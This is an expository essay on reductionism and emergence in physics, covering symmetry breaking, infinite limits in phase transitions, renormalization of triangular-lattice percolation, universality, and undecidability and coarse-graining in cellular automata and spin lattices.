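A symmetry is a change of viewpoint, such as swapping left and right, that leaves a system looking the same. A system breaks a symmetry when the laws that govern it have the symmetry but its state does not. In a ferroelectric crystal, for example, every repeating unit has a dipole moment, and an electric field can reverse these moments. The state with all the moments reversed has exactly the same energy, but the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunnelling would convert one state into the other within the age of the universe.

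The laws therefore imply that the crystal will have a direction but don't determine which one. A small disturbance while the crystal forms can determine which of the two it has. This limits what someone can deduce from the laws alone, but Weinberg's grand reductionism already exempts such accidents.

Ordinary crystals break a different symmetry. The laws treat every point in space alike, but the atoms of a crystal sit at regular intervals, so moving the whole pattern by half an interval produces a different arrangement. The atoms have less energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so a push on one end moves the whole crystal. Anderson explains the rigidity of most solids this way. He considered superconductivity, in which a current flows without resistance, a less obvious kind of rigidity. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had every fundamental law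 they needed.

Those thirty years are good evidence against the constructionist hypothesis as a claim about practice. They are also evidence for reduction, because the eventual explanation required no new fundamental law. In *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991), Anderson objected to two physicists who had written that branches other than particle physics only apply fundamental laws known since the 1920s. If broken symmetry was not fundamental, he asked, what was it? The disagreement is partly about what "fundamental" means. Weinberg's arrows of explanation start from the most fundamental principles, whereas Anderson also called a principle fundamental if it was general and took original research to find.

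Anderson's strongest claim about derivation concerns the shape of atomic nuclei. Three, four or ten particles orbiting one another do not clearly form a rotating "plate" or "football". Physicists work out which energy levels a large body of that shape would have, and then recognise an imperfect version of the pattern in a real nucleus. Anderson thought that anyone starting from the laws with a computer would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the solution to a finite one, and he called both steps impossible. This was too pessimistic, because nuclear calculations that start from protons and neutrons deal with finite nuclei directly. But a physicist still needs the concept of a rotating body to recognise rotation in a list of energies.

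### Why sharp phase transitions need infinitely many parts

A phase transition is an abrupt change in a material, such as boiling or the loss of magnetism on heating. Thermodynamics represents it as a singularity, a point where some quantity jumps, has a sharp corner or becomes infinite. Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of materials from their parts. Under widely applicable assumptions, it cannot produce a singularity from a finite number of parts.

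At absolute temperature T, the probability of a state s with energy E(s) is proportional to e^(−E(s)/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding these exponentials over all the states gives Z, and the free energy is F = −kT ln Z. Physicists obtain the magnetisation, the heat capacity and other properties by differentiating F. In a model with finitely many parts, each of which has finitely many states, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive functions. Z is therefore smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth, and F has no jumps or corners at any temperature above absolute zero.

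An infinite sum or limit of smooth functions need not be smooth. The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) give the standard treatment, which divides the free energy by the number of parts N and lets N go to infinity. Physicists once disagreed about whether they needed this limit. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, mentions that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a 1937 meeting. Leo Kadanoff later gave the name "extended singularity theorem" to the conclusion that the limit is needed, although Butterfield considers it a robust argument rather than a rigorous theorem.

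A simple magnet illustrates what happens. Each part is a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Let h be the strength of an outside magnetic field, measured by comparing its effect on one spin's energy with kT. The average value of a single spin is then

m = (eʰ − e⁻ʰ)/(eʰ + e⁻ʰ) = tanh h

Now suppose N spins are so tightly coupled that they always point the same way. They respond like one spin that is N times as strong, so m = tanh(Nh). In a weak field of h = 0.01, m is 0.01 for a single spin, 0.76 for a block of 100, and about four billionths less than 1 for a block of 1,000.

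For any finite N, the graph of m against h is a smooth curve through zero with slope N at that point. In the limit of infinite N, m jumps from −1 for every negative h to +1 for every positive h. The order of the limits therefore matters. If h goes to zero first, m is zero for every N and stays zero as N grows. If N goes to infinity first, m is 1 for every positive h and stays 1 as h shrinks to zero. Writers in the debate about reduction call such a limit singular because the infinite case has a feature, here a jump, that no finite case has.

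The average magnetization is zero at h = 0 because the two directions are equally probable, which also explains the missing dipole moment of ammonia. A large magnet nevertheless keeps its direction because reversing it would take too long. Magnetic grains a few nanometres across do reverse spontaneously, so the behaviour depends on size in magnets, as it does in molecules.

### Renormalization on a triangular lattice

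Physicists often use renormalization to find the law that holds near a transition, because they cannot infer it just from knowing that the transition becomes sharp. They repeatedly replace small groups of parts with single parts and track how the description changes. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (Kadanoff, 2011) describes renormalization as a method for connecting theories of processes at different length scales.

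Percolation is a convenient example because it involves no forces, energies or time. Each site of a triangular lattice is occupied with probability p, independently of the others. Neighbouring occupied sites belong to the same cluster. Whether some cluster is infinite depends on a single arrangement of occupied sites, so the property is static.

*Critical exponents for two-dimensional percolation* (Smirnov and Werner, 2001) states that there is almost surely no infinite cluster when p is 1/2 or less, and almost surely exactly one when p is greater. On a finite patch, the probability that a cluster crosses from side to side is a polynomial in p, so it rises smoothly. As with the magnet, the change is perfectly sharp only on an infinite lattice.

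Reynolds, Stanley and Klein (1977), in *A real-space renormalization group for site and bond percolation*, developed a method that renormalizes the probabilities directly. On the triangular lattice it works like this:

1. Divide the lattice into triangles of three sites, so that every site belongs to exactly one triangle.
2. Replace each triangle with one new site, and count it as occupied if at least two of the three old sites are.
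3. Shrink the picture by a factor of √3, so that the new sites are as far apart as the old ones were.

All three sites of a triangle are occupied with probability p³. Exactly two are occupied with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the empty one. The new probability is therefore

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Two starting values on either side of 1/2 soon move apart:

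| Steps | Starting from 0.45 | Starting from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

After eight steps, each site represents 3⁸ = 6,561 original sites. At that scale, the first lattice is almost empty and the second is almost full. Each step coarse-grains the lattice by mapping the eight possible states of a triangle to two, so nobody could recover the original arrangement from the result.

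A fixed point is a value of p that the step leaves unchanged. Setting p′ = p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The lattice is empty at p = 0 and full at p = 1. At p = 1/2, it looks statistically the same at every scale, which marks the transition.

The same formula yields a law for the size of the clusters. The correlation length ξ is the typical radius of a finite cluster, and near the transition it grows in proportion to |p − 1/2|^(−ν). The number ν is a critical exponent, which specifies how fast a quantity grows or shrinks as the transition approaches. The derivative of 3p² − 2p³ is 6p − 6p², which equals 3/2 at the fixed point. Each step therefore multiplies a small distance from 1/2 by 3/2, while it divides all lengths by √3. The two changes are consistent only if (3/2)^ν = √3, so

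ν = ln √3 / ln(3/2) ≈ 1.355

Smirnov and Werner proved that the exact value is 4/3, so the estimate is about 1.6 per cent too high. The error arises because two neighbouring triangles can both count as occupied even though their occupied sites do not touch. Also, a triangle with only one occupied site counts as empty, even though that site may connect two clusters.

The majority rule treats occupied and empty sites alike, which guarantees a fixed point at 1/2, so obtaining the exact threshold is a weak test of the method. The estimate of ν is a better test because this symmetry does not guarantee its accuracy. A short calculation on three sites closely approximates a law about clusters of unlimited size, although it omits nearly everything about how the sites are arranged.

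The result depends on the dimension of the lattice. In a single line of sites, one gap breaks a cluster. If a block of b sites counts as occupied only when all of them are, then p′ = pᵇ, and repeating this step drives any value below 1 towards zero. The transition therefore moves to p = 1 and the exponent becomes 1, and both results are exact in this case.

### Universality

Renormalization also explains universality, the fact that very different materials obey the same law near a transition. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses water and carbon dioxide as examples. Below a critical temperature, about 647 kelvin for water and 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide, liquid and vapour can coexist with different densities. The difference in density shrinks to zero as the temperature rises towards the critical value. Close to that point, the difference is proportional to ε^β,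 where ε is the relative distance from the critical temperature. The exponent β is the same for both fluids.

In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted data for eight fluids, with each density and temperature expressed as a fraction of its critical value, and all eight fell on the same curve. Magnets follow a law of the same form when they lose their magnetism on heating. Batterman reproduces older values for the exponent in this law: about 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet in which neighbouring spins tend to align. Later estimates for both the fluids and the model are close to 0.33. The exponent for the two-dimensional Ising model is 1/8.

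Kadanoff hypothesized that the exponents depend only on the system's dimension and the symmetry that the transition breaks. A realistic model has many parameters, such as the strengths of the forces between near and more distant neighbours, and renormalization changes all of them at once. Close to a fixed point, most differences between materials shrink with each step, and only a few grow. The factors by which those few grow determine the exponents, as the factor of 3/2 determined ν. Materials that approach the same fixed point therefore have the same exponents, even if their molecules differ.

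The evidence in percolation is partly numerical. In *On the universality of crossing probabilities*, Langlands, Pichet and colleagues measured how often clusters crossed rectangles of different proportions in six models on square, hexagonal and triangular lattices. The results agreed within the limits of measurement. Proof is much harder, and *Criticality, universality, and isoradiality* (2014) reports that physicists believed the exponents did not depend on the lattice, but that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional values essentially only for sites on the triangular lattice. So even in a model with one simple rule, a law can be well supported and still lack a general deduction.

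Universality partly answers Fodor's question of why different materials produce the same regularities. They do so when the differences between them disappear under coarse-graining. This answer covers fluids and magnets near a critical point, but money and pain may not work the same way.

### Whether the infinite limit blocks reduction

A kettle contains finitely many molecules, yet the usual theory of boiling requires infinitely many. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for reduction. In *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking* (2009), Batterman argues that singularities are crucial to understanding at least some emergent features of the world. According to *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), Batterman accepts that Nagel's kind of deduction probably works when a limit is not singular, but thinks it best to stop talking of reduction when it is.

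In 2005 Batterman went further and wrote that real systems have "genuine physical discontinuities", which is hard to reconcile with their being made of finitely many atoms. Butterfield points out that Batterman later called this wording sloppy and preferred to speak of a genuine qualitative change.

Batterman's better argument is that explaining each case separately does not explain why the cases share a pattern. The sizes and shapes of the drops in a shower could explain the bands of one particular rainbow, but repeating this for every rainbow would not explain why they all have the same pattern. Likewise, eight separate derivations for Guggenheim's eight fluids would leave their agreement looking like a coincidence. Renormalization explains the agreement, and the usual explanation depends on a fixed point at which the correlation length is infinite.

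Butterfield answers that physicists can deduce the novel behaviour from the theory of the parts if that theory includes the infinite limit. Deduction fails only if one insists on a finite N and also defines a phase transition by a singularity. He also argues that a weaker version of this behaviour already appears at finite N, and that only this version is physically real.

To show that there is no mystery, Butterfield describes a curve much like the magnet's. It is −1 to the left of −1/N, rises in a straight line with slope N, and is +1 to the right of 1/N. The curve is continuous for every finite N but not in the limit, which makes infinity look special if we consider only continuity. But when N is 10²³, the finite and limiting curves differ only within 10⁻²³ of zero. A physicist can therefore use the infinite model for its convenience and accuracy without believing that anything infinite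 exists.

Phase transitions in finite systems, such as water boiling in a kettle, still need a definition. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the free energy has a singularity in the infinite limit and N is large enough. "Large enough" is vague, but the ordinary word "boil" is vague too. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) makes the idea more quantitative by comparing systems of increasing size and checking whether their properties converge on those of the infinite system. On this account, large finite systems have "incipient singularities", which are indistinguishable in practice from real ones.

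Finite size also has effects that the infinite model leaves out. Very close to a critical point, the correlation length can become as large as the sample itself. Quantities that seemed to be diverging then form tall, narrow peaks of finite height. In a thin film, the critical exponents change from their three-dimensional to their two-dimensional values as the correlation length approaches the film's thickness. These cross-overs are strong evidence for Butterfield's view that the infinite model is an approximation, because physicists can predict where it will fail.

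Others dispute the inference from singular limits to irreducibility. *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) uses an electrical oscillator whose equations have a singular limit, and argues that the lower-level equations still fully explain its behaviour. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) suggests that broken symmetry can explain some emergent phenomena without appealing to infinite quantities. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) sides with Butterfield and several other critics of Batterman, and warns against confusing properties of an idealisation with those of the real system it approximates.

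Two other recent papers defend infinite models. *Comment on "There is No Quantum World" by Jeffrey Bub* (2025) argues that an infinite limit can be useful to physics even though no real system reaches it. Butterfield would agree. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) goes further, conjecturing that infinite systems may be essential to understanding how things settle into equilibrium. A finite isolated system eventually returns close to its starting state, so it never settles for good. But Butterfield's reply works here too, because a large system takes so long to return that it behaves almost exactly as if it had settled over any period someone could observe.

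Butterfield shows that a singular limit is compatible with deduction, which defeats the general argument that singularities imply irreducibility. He does not show that every higher-level law can be deduced this way. He admits that most systems lack a well-defined infinite limit of this kind, and some infinite systems have properties that no procedure can determine from their rules. Batterman is right that separate derivations do not explain universality. But physicists using renormalization start from a lower-level model and work out which of its details stop mattering, so the method is better evidence for a different kind of reduction than for the absence of reduction.

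Neither view makes the constructionist hypothesis tenable. A theorist must know which quantity to follow and which limit to take before carrying out Butterfield's deduction. Anderson complained that the fundamental laws do not provide such ideas, and physicists took thirty years to find them for superconductivity.

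## Behaviour that can be found only by running the rules

The theorist in Anderson's argument knows the laws but lacks the right concepts. In the Game of Life, a person can have the complete rules, the exact starting state and every concept needed, and still know of no way to find out what a pattern will do except to run it. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about this obstacle, some of which also apply to models of physical materials.

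### Weak emergence and shortcuts

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau defines a property of a whole as weakly emergent if the parts cannot have that kind of property, and if someone who knows the rules and all the lower-level facts can derive it, but only by simulation. Simulation means working out the state of every element at every step, so a property is not weakly emergent if a shortcut, usually a formula, gives the answer without going through the steps.

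A lone glider has a shortcut, since after 4n steps it is n cells further right and n cells further down. Bedau's example of a pattern without one is the R pentomino, which also has five live cells:

```
.XX
XX.
.X.
```

This pattern expands, scatters debris and sends out gliders. Bedau writes that the only way to learn whether it grows forever is to let it run. After 1,103 steps, only still patterns, flipping bars and six gliders that keep moving away remain, and the number of live cells stays at 116. Bedau counts the end of the growth as weakly emergent.

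Disorderly behaviour can sometimes be predicted without running every step. In the one-dimensional automaton called rule 90, a cell becomes live when exactly one of its two neighbours is live, and a disordered row stays disordered. If live cells are written as 1 and dead cells as 0, each new value is the sum of the two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. After two steps, a cell equals the sum of the starting values two places to its left and right, because its own starting value enters twice and cancels. The same cancellation happens at every doubling, so after 2ᵏ steps each cell is the sum of the starting values of the two cells 2ᵏ places away, and one addition gives its value even after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps.

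Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for the R pentomino, the end of its growth would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. If no shortcut exists, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Weak emergence is therefore objective, but hard to establish. Watching the R pentomino shows that it stops growing, but not that there is no quicker way to find out. Bill Gosper's 1984 program Hashlife stores the results for blocks of cells it has already processed and reuses them, which lets it skip enormous numbers of steps on regular patterns.

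The same problem affects Bedau's claims about variants of the game. In "3-3 Life", a cell is live at the next step exactly when it has three live neighbours now. Bedau reports that every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few still patterns and flipping bars. He still considers the absence of growth weakly emergent, because people learned this law by watching runs rather than deducing it from the rules. But a mathematician might yet prove the law, and by Bedau's own standard a short derivation would then have existed all along.

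Bedau thinks the lack of a shortcut by itself gives a higher-level explanation little importance. Suppose a disordered pattern happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of the individual cells. If a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, sends out an identical stream, the higher-level explanation adds that any other gun of the same type would have done the same, even with different cells. Bedau regards the gun's stream as evidence of a real higher-level structure, and the disordered pattern's as showing only a limit on what people can work out.

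### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome is substantially shorter than running it. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) calls the definition somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, and because Wolfram allowed some "superficial" reducibility without a clear limit. The paper therefore uses the term for processes whose eventual behaviour no algorithm can determine. This is a different condition, because running such a process for a million steps still gives its state at that point, even though no algorithm can determine its eventual behaviour.

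Computer scientists have proved a general version of Wolfram's idea for a fixed number of steps. It applies to automata that can act as computers, such as the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, a stream of gliders can carry information, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and other patterns can combine the streams as the logic gates in a chip do. John Conway proved that such parts can carry out any computation. Paul Rendell later built a Turing machine from them, with a tape of symbols that it reads and writes.

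Suppose a method could always tell, long before step t, whether a chosen cell would be live at step t. A programmer could build a pattern that applies this method to itself and then puts the cell in the opposite state. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method exists. The full proof has to allow for the time lost in running the method inside the automaton, so it does not rule out predictions made only slightly before step t. Any general method of prediction will therefore fail to save much time on some patterns, but shortcuts can still exist for gliders and many other patterns.

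Other theorems concern computers with many processors. Extra processors can share the work within one step of a simulation, but each step has to wait for the one before. In 1996 David Griffeath and Cristopher Moore studied Life without Death, a variant in which live cells never die, and proved that predicting it is "P-complete". This means that if many processors could predict it drastically faster than one, they could also drastically speed up every problem that one computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved the same for the automaton rule 110 in 2006. Most computer scientists believe that not every such problem can be sped up this much, but no one has proved it, so these results are only conditional evidence of irreducibility.

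Claims that a particular rule is irreducible from a particular starting state usually have weaker support, namely that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one. Wolfram acknowledged this in 2019 when he offered a prize for settling whether any shortcut can compute the central column of rule 30, one of his main examples.

### Patterns whose fate no method can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if p halts, and halts if p does not. When D is given its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Questions like this, which no algorithm can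 answer correctly in every case, are called undecidable.

No general method can determine whether any given Turing machine halts, and Abbott applies this result to the Game of Life. Any Turing machine and its input can be translated into a pattern of live cells, so a general method for determining whether a pattern ever reaches an unchanging or repeating state would also determine whether a machine halts. Therefore no such method exists. The translation needs some care, because a machine stuck in a small loop also produces a repeating pattern. One remedy is to give the machine a counter that grows for as long as it runs, so that the pattern can repeat only if the machine halts.

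If the pattern eventually settles, running it for long enough will show this. But if it has not settled after a trillion steps, it may settle at the next one or never. Bedau's weakly emergent properties can be derived by a finite simulation, and he notes that a stronger notion would cover properties whose simulation would be infinite. Never settling can be a property of that stronger kind.

*Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) makes the related point that people can construct a starting state in the Game of Life whose final result is "genuinely undecidable". This needs qualification, because for any single pattern, either a program that prints "it settles" or one that prints "it never settles" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. There may, however, be no proof of which answer is right. For example, a programmer could build a pattern that searches through every possible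 proof in standard set theory and settles only if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the pattern never settles, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this cannot be proved within set theory. A mathematician could prove it from stronger axioms, but the same question would then arise about whether those axioms are consistent.

### Testing Abbott's inference

Abbott uses the Turing machine as a counterexample to Weinberg, because nobody can derive the laws of this higher level from the rules for cells. He adds that these laws still constrain the cells, since the undecidability of halting makes the fate of patterns undecidable too. He calls this relation "downward entailment" and proposes it as a replacement for downward causation. It requires no new force, because only the rules turn cells on and off.

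Abbott (2009), in *The reductionist blind spot*, argues that eliminating higher levels in favour of lower ones leaves out something real, and that the key relation between levels is implementation rather than composition. To illustrate the higher level's independence, Abbott imagines anthropologists who visit a tribe whose faces are grids of blinking cells. They discover the rules of the Game of Life, which account for every blink, including those of Hacka, a teenager who has programmed her face to be a Turing machine. But a scientist who knew only the rules could not describe what she is computing.

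Turing's theorem does not depend on the rules for cells. But downward entailment also needs the premise that a particular pattern implements a particular machine, and that premise follows from the rules. Rendell could check it by working out how each kind of component behaves, which takes a limited number of steps, and then checking that the components fit together. Abbott himself lists this as one of two things that anyone who builds such a machine has to show.

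A reductionist can therefore accept the whole argument. The undecidability of the Game of Life follows from the rules together with ordinary mathematics, which physicists use in every derivation. In a later paper, Abbott considers someone who adds the rules for cells to the premises of Turing's theorem and calls the theorem a consequence of the rules. He replies that the proof wouldn't use these added premises, so the theorem doesn't depend on them. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't provide an example of a law about cells that the rules don't determine.

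Downward entailment also depends on the lower level more than its name suggests. Abbott's example outside the Game of Life is a wheel rolling down a hill. A person can calculate the path of any molecule in the wheel from the wheel's shape and motion, but only while the wheel stays in one piece. Similarly, a stray glider can wreck a Turing machine on the grid, and the theory of Turing machines then no longer applies to those cells. The lower-level rules determine whether the glider hits. Brodu describes downward entailment as reasoning at the higher level and then using supervenience to carry the result down, which means the lower level still fully determines what happens.

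Abbott's later paper comes close to this view. It discusses a 2012 workshop at which Weinberg insisted that fundamental laws entail the others. He gave the example of a triangle of sticks or pencil lines, whose angles add up to 180 degrees because the Earth's gravity is too weak to curve space much. Abbott takes this to mean that physics determines where a theorem of geometry applies but does not prove the theorem, and concludes that Weinberg and Anderson disagree less than they seem to. That reading fits the triangle but not Weinberg's whole position. At the same workshop he cited the derivation of Kepler's laws from Newton's, and Kepler's laws are empirical claims about planets, not mathematical theorems.

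The claim about a blind spot is strongest as a claim about concepts. In his 2007 article, Abbott writes that no set of equations about cells can describe what the machine computes, unless the equations themselves model a Turing machine. This exception matters because a reductionist could write a long definition, using only terms for cells, that specifies which groups of cells count as which symbols on the tape, and could then state what Hacka is computing. But the definition would fit only this design, and it would not help anyone see what her face has in common with a laptop. A reductionist who refuses to use such definitions does have a blind spot, but reductionism does not require this refusal.

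### Undecidable magnets and energy gaps

Several physicists have applied the argument to models of matter. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) apply it to the Ising lattice, a grid of spins that each take the value 0 or 1 and interact only with their neighbours. They design the interactions so that finding the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy, amounts to carrying out a computation.

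A small example shows how energy can encode logic. Give three spins a, b and c the energy

E = ab − 2ac − 2bc + 3c

If a and b are both 1, the energy is 1 − c, which is lowest when c is 1. If only one of them is 1, the energy is c, and if neither is, it is 3c. Both are lowest when c is 0. So at the lowest energy, c is 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, as in an AND gate.

Gu and colleagues tile a flat lattice with blocks of spins. In the lattice's ground state, each band of blocks encodes the state of a one-dimensional automaton one step after the band before it. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting state, so the ground state contains the automaton's whole history, with one direction of the lattice representing time. They also add "magnifier" blocks, which are almost all 1s or almost all 0s depending on the state of one cell. The lattice's overall magnetisation then shows whether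 more or less than half of the automaton's cells are live, averaged over all time. For an automaton that can act as a computer, no algorithm can determine this in every case. So no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice, and the same is true of its correlation length and several other standard quantities.

The magnetisation is a static property, but it is as hard to determine as how a run turns out, because the arrangement of spins encodes a run.

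Gu and colleagues conclude that any law governing these quantities must be logically independent of the interactions between the spins, which goes further than their proof. The interactions still fix the magnetisation of each lattice, and the theorem rules out a single method that works for all of them. They also prove a stronger result, that for each such quantity there is some particular lattice whose value nobody can prove. If a proof always existed, a computer could find it by checking every possible proof, and that would be a general method. But like the pattern that searches set theory for a contradiction, these lattices are special constructions. Gu and colleagues also suggest that the three-dimensional Ising model may lack a known exact solution because none exists. This is speculation, since the theorem applies to an infinite family of lattices and not to that model in particular.

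In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar result for quantum materials. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest energy and its next lowest, in the limit of infinite size. Whether there is a gap affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. They constructed a family of two-dimensional lattices of quantum spins, each of which has a gap or lacks one depending on whether a certain Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can determine which lattices in the family have a gap. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports that later work extended this to one-dimensional chains. It also shows that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary two-dimensional supersymmetric theory breaks its supersymmetry, a symmetry between two types of particle.

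Even a system with one moving part can behave undecidably. Moore proved in 1990 that a single particle moving in three dimensions can simulate a Turing machine if the digits of its position serve as the tape. However, every result of this kind requires something infinite, which in Moore's case is the number of digits.

| System | Undecidable question | What has to be infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | Does the pattern ever settle? | The grid and the time allowed |
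| Ising lattice | What is the magnetisation of the ground state? | The lattice |
| Quantum spins | Is there a spectral gap? | The lattice |
| Single particle | Does it ever reach a given region? | The digits of its position and the time allowed |

The finite versions are all decidable. A Game of Life grid of 10 by 10 cells, with opposite edges joined, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Any run must repeat a state within that many steps, so an observer who waits that long will know its fate. At a billion steps a second, the worst case would take 40 trillion years. A finite block of spins also has finitely many arrangements, and a computer can in principle compare them all.

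*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* discusses the objection that the spectral gap theorem is meaningless because real materials are finite. Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand real ones, as they do with phase transitions. Butterfield's answer to Batterman weakens that reply, because it treats the infinite model as an approximation to a large finite one. But the undecidability theorems also limit Butterfield's approach. Suppose a formula gave, for every material in Cubitt's family, a size beyond which larger samples would behave like the infinite one. A physicist could then calculate one sample of that size and settle whether the infinite material has a gap. Since nobody can settle this for the whole family, no such formula exists. Some of these materials must therefore look gapless in every sample up to an enormous size and then turn out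 to have a gap, or the reverse, so calculating ever larger samples gives no general guarantee about the next size up.

### Simpler rules for complicated automata

A process can be irreducible in full detail and still be easy to predict in outline. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), using the 256 "elementary" automata, where cells lie in a row and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns live or dead to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

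Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a coarse-graining P that turns each block into a single cell of a new automaton. They required that

P(run the old rule for N steps) = run the new rule for one step on P(starting state)

for every starting state, with no approximation. If this holds, anyone who wants only the coarse information can run the new automaton and ignore the old one.

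Their best example is rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. Under this rule, a cell is live at the next step if the three cells centred on it are 111, 100 or 001. The cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as live only if all three of its cells are live. For three cells in a row to be live at the next step, the overlapping triples centred on them must all be on the list. 111 can be followed only by 111, since 110 is not on the list. 100 can be followed by 001, but nothing on the list can follow 001. So three live cells in a row can come only from five live cells in a row, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. After three steps, a block is therefore live exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were live at the start. The blocks thus follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which every live region shrinks steadily from both ends.

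The new rule is exact, but it retains little information. If half the cells are live at random, only one block in 512 will be fully live after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse description is soon almost all zeros, while the pattern beneath it keeps changing.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions of these with live and dead exchanged. They did not know whether a larger search would have succeeded. The 240 successes include reductions that predict very little. Rule 110, with its mirror image and similar variants, was the only elementary rule they could name as provably irreducible. They reduced it to rule 0, under which every cell dies at once, by exploiting the fact that rule 110 never produces the block 01010. Their P gives 1 for that block and 0 for everything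 else, so the new automaton predicts only that a block which cannot appear will not appear. Song and Grochow (2020) point out in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that every reduction to rule 0 works this way.

Rule 110 also has less trivial coarse-grainings, into automata whose cells have many possible states. With blocks of 11 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the 2,048 possible states of a block by 463, which still leaves a complicated automaton. They also built an automaton in which each cell has two parts, one following rule 110 and the other following rule 128. Ignoring the first part leaves rule 128, which proves that an irreducible process can have a non-trivial simple description. However, the two parts never affect each other, so the combined automaton is a poor model of a gas or an organism.

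Song and Grochow later extended the search with a faster algorithm that abandons a candidate P as soon as it fails. They tried every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. For seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible maps, too many to check one at a time. They found 56 new reductions of one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in 2006 that almost every automaton has some coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough, but such a coarse-graining may not preserve anything an observer would want to know.

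These experiments show that an irreducible process can still be predictable at some level, and that irreducibility in Wolfram's sense does not make every higher-level property weakly emergent in Bedau's. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the question as well as the rules. Finding the exact state of rule 146 after a million steps may require running it, but predicting whether a block will be fully live only requires checking whether enough of the cells around it were live at the start.

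### Which claim about reduction fails

All of these results are consistent with supervenience. In the Game of Life, the starting state and the rules determine every later state of the grid, even when the grid contains a Turing machine. The interactions between spins likewise determine the magnetisation of each lattice.

The theorems refute the idea that anyone who knows the rules can always find the outcome much faster than by running them. That idea concerns deducibility in practice, and its failure is often harmless because running the rules is quick enough. A laptop runs the R pentomino for 1,103 steps in a fraction of a second. The lack of a shortcut matters more for systems like the weather, where simulating every molecule is infeasible and forecasters depend on higher-level descriptions that leave the molecules out.

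Behaviour can still be deduced in principle for finite systems and for any fixed number of steps, because a simulation is itself a deduction. For infinite systems and unlimited time, the answer depends on what counts as a deduction. A finite calculation from the rules and the starting state cannot answer every question about what eventually happens. Chalmers' other case, in which the deduction starts from all the facts throughout space and time, avoids this problem, because an imaginary being that could survey the complete record of an infinite run would see whether the pattern ever settled, without needing an algorithm.

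Whether undecidability counts against Weinberg's claim that higher-level laws follow from lower-level ones therefore depends on what "follow" means. If it means that a finite proof exists, the claim fails for some true generalisations about some infinite systems. Undecidability is no objection if "follow" means only that the lower-level laws guarantee that the higher-level ones are true. The known counterexamples are also systems designed to contain a computer. A critic who wanted to use them against Weinberg's view of the weather would have to show that some law about cold fronts is undecidable in the same way, which neither Abbott nor Gu and colleagues attempt.

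## When a higher-level description can predict on its own

A higher-level description is closed if adding lower-level detail would not improve predictions of future higher-level states. A weather forecast that leaves out individual molecules, for example, succeeds only to the extent that including them would not have changed the forecast.

### A test for closure

For a deterministic rule, there are two ways to reach a higher-level prediction, and closure requires them to agree. Let F be the rule that turns each lower-level state into the next, and let P be a coarse-graining. One way is to apply F and then coarse-grain the result. The other is to coarse-grain first and then apply a higher-level rule G. The description is closed if there is a G such that

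P(F(s)) = G(P(s)) for every state s

Mathematicians then say that P commutes with the change over time. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the same condition when they reduced rule 146 to rule 128, except that one step of the new rule corresponded to several steps of the old one.

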